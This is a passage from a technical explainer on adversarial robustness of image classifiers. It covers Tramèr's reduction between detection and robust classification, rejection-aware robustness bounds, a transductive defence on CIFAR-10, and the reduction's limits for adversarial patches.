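- an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, without the defender being able to tell the attacked inputs from natural ones
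- a defence of size about S that either answers correctly or notices the attack, against every attacker much smaller than √S.

Ignoring constants, a side with a trillion gates could beat any opponent with far fewer than a million. The result doesn't show which case applies to photographs. It also covers batches of inputs and sets no limit on how far an input may be from a natural one, so there is no ε to halve and Tramèr's construction doesn't apply directly.

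For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, one constructed case has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in computing power is smaller. A defender can still succeed in this case by doing more computation after seeing the input. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions.

### When rejecting an image has a cost

Tramèr's definition penalises a detector for rejecting clean images but not for rejecting images with tiny, harmless changes, even though a car whose detector rejected road signs because of such changes would be of little use. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MNIST. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of test images, some change of 0.02 or less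 caused it to reject the image.

They therefore require the system to label small changes correctly and allow it to reject only larger ones. If α is now the share of the budget within which rejection counts as an error, and δ sets how close to a boundary the system rejects images, the underlying two-class classifier must be robust at

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha + \delta)\epsilon, \; (1 - \delta)\epsilon\}$$

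With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. Suppose the budget is 8 and the system must correctly label every image altered by up to 2, so α = 1/4. The best choice of δ is 3/8, which makes both terms equal to 5, so the classifier must be robust at 5 instead of 4. If the system may never reject an altered image, the classifier must be robust at the full 8, so the detector offers no advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in general.

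*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the converse to build a defence. The system chooses its classifier after receiving the unlabelled test images, which is called transduction, and rejects images close to a decision boundary. In theory, the combination can tolerate changes three times as large as transduction alone can, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. In practice, the paper reports 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cites. That improvement is plausible by Tramèr's standard, since a classifier without rejection had already scored 79% at half that perturbation size. This check is only rough because his theorem assumes a system that stays fixed during testing.

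*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a study of how people copy a model by querying it, applies the reduction to detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It argues that someone who knew the labels and could detect such inputs robustly could already classify robustly, and so would have less reason to copy the model.

The reduction doesn't cover every kind of attack. An adversarial patch, for instance, can completely change one small region of an image, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one slightly larger patch, so this measure violates the triangle inequality the proof depends on. Tramèr left open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.
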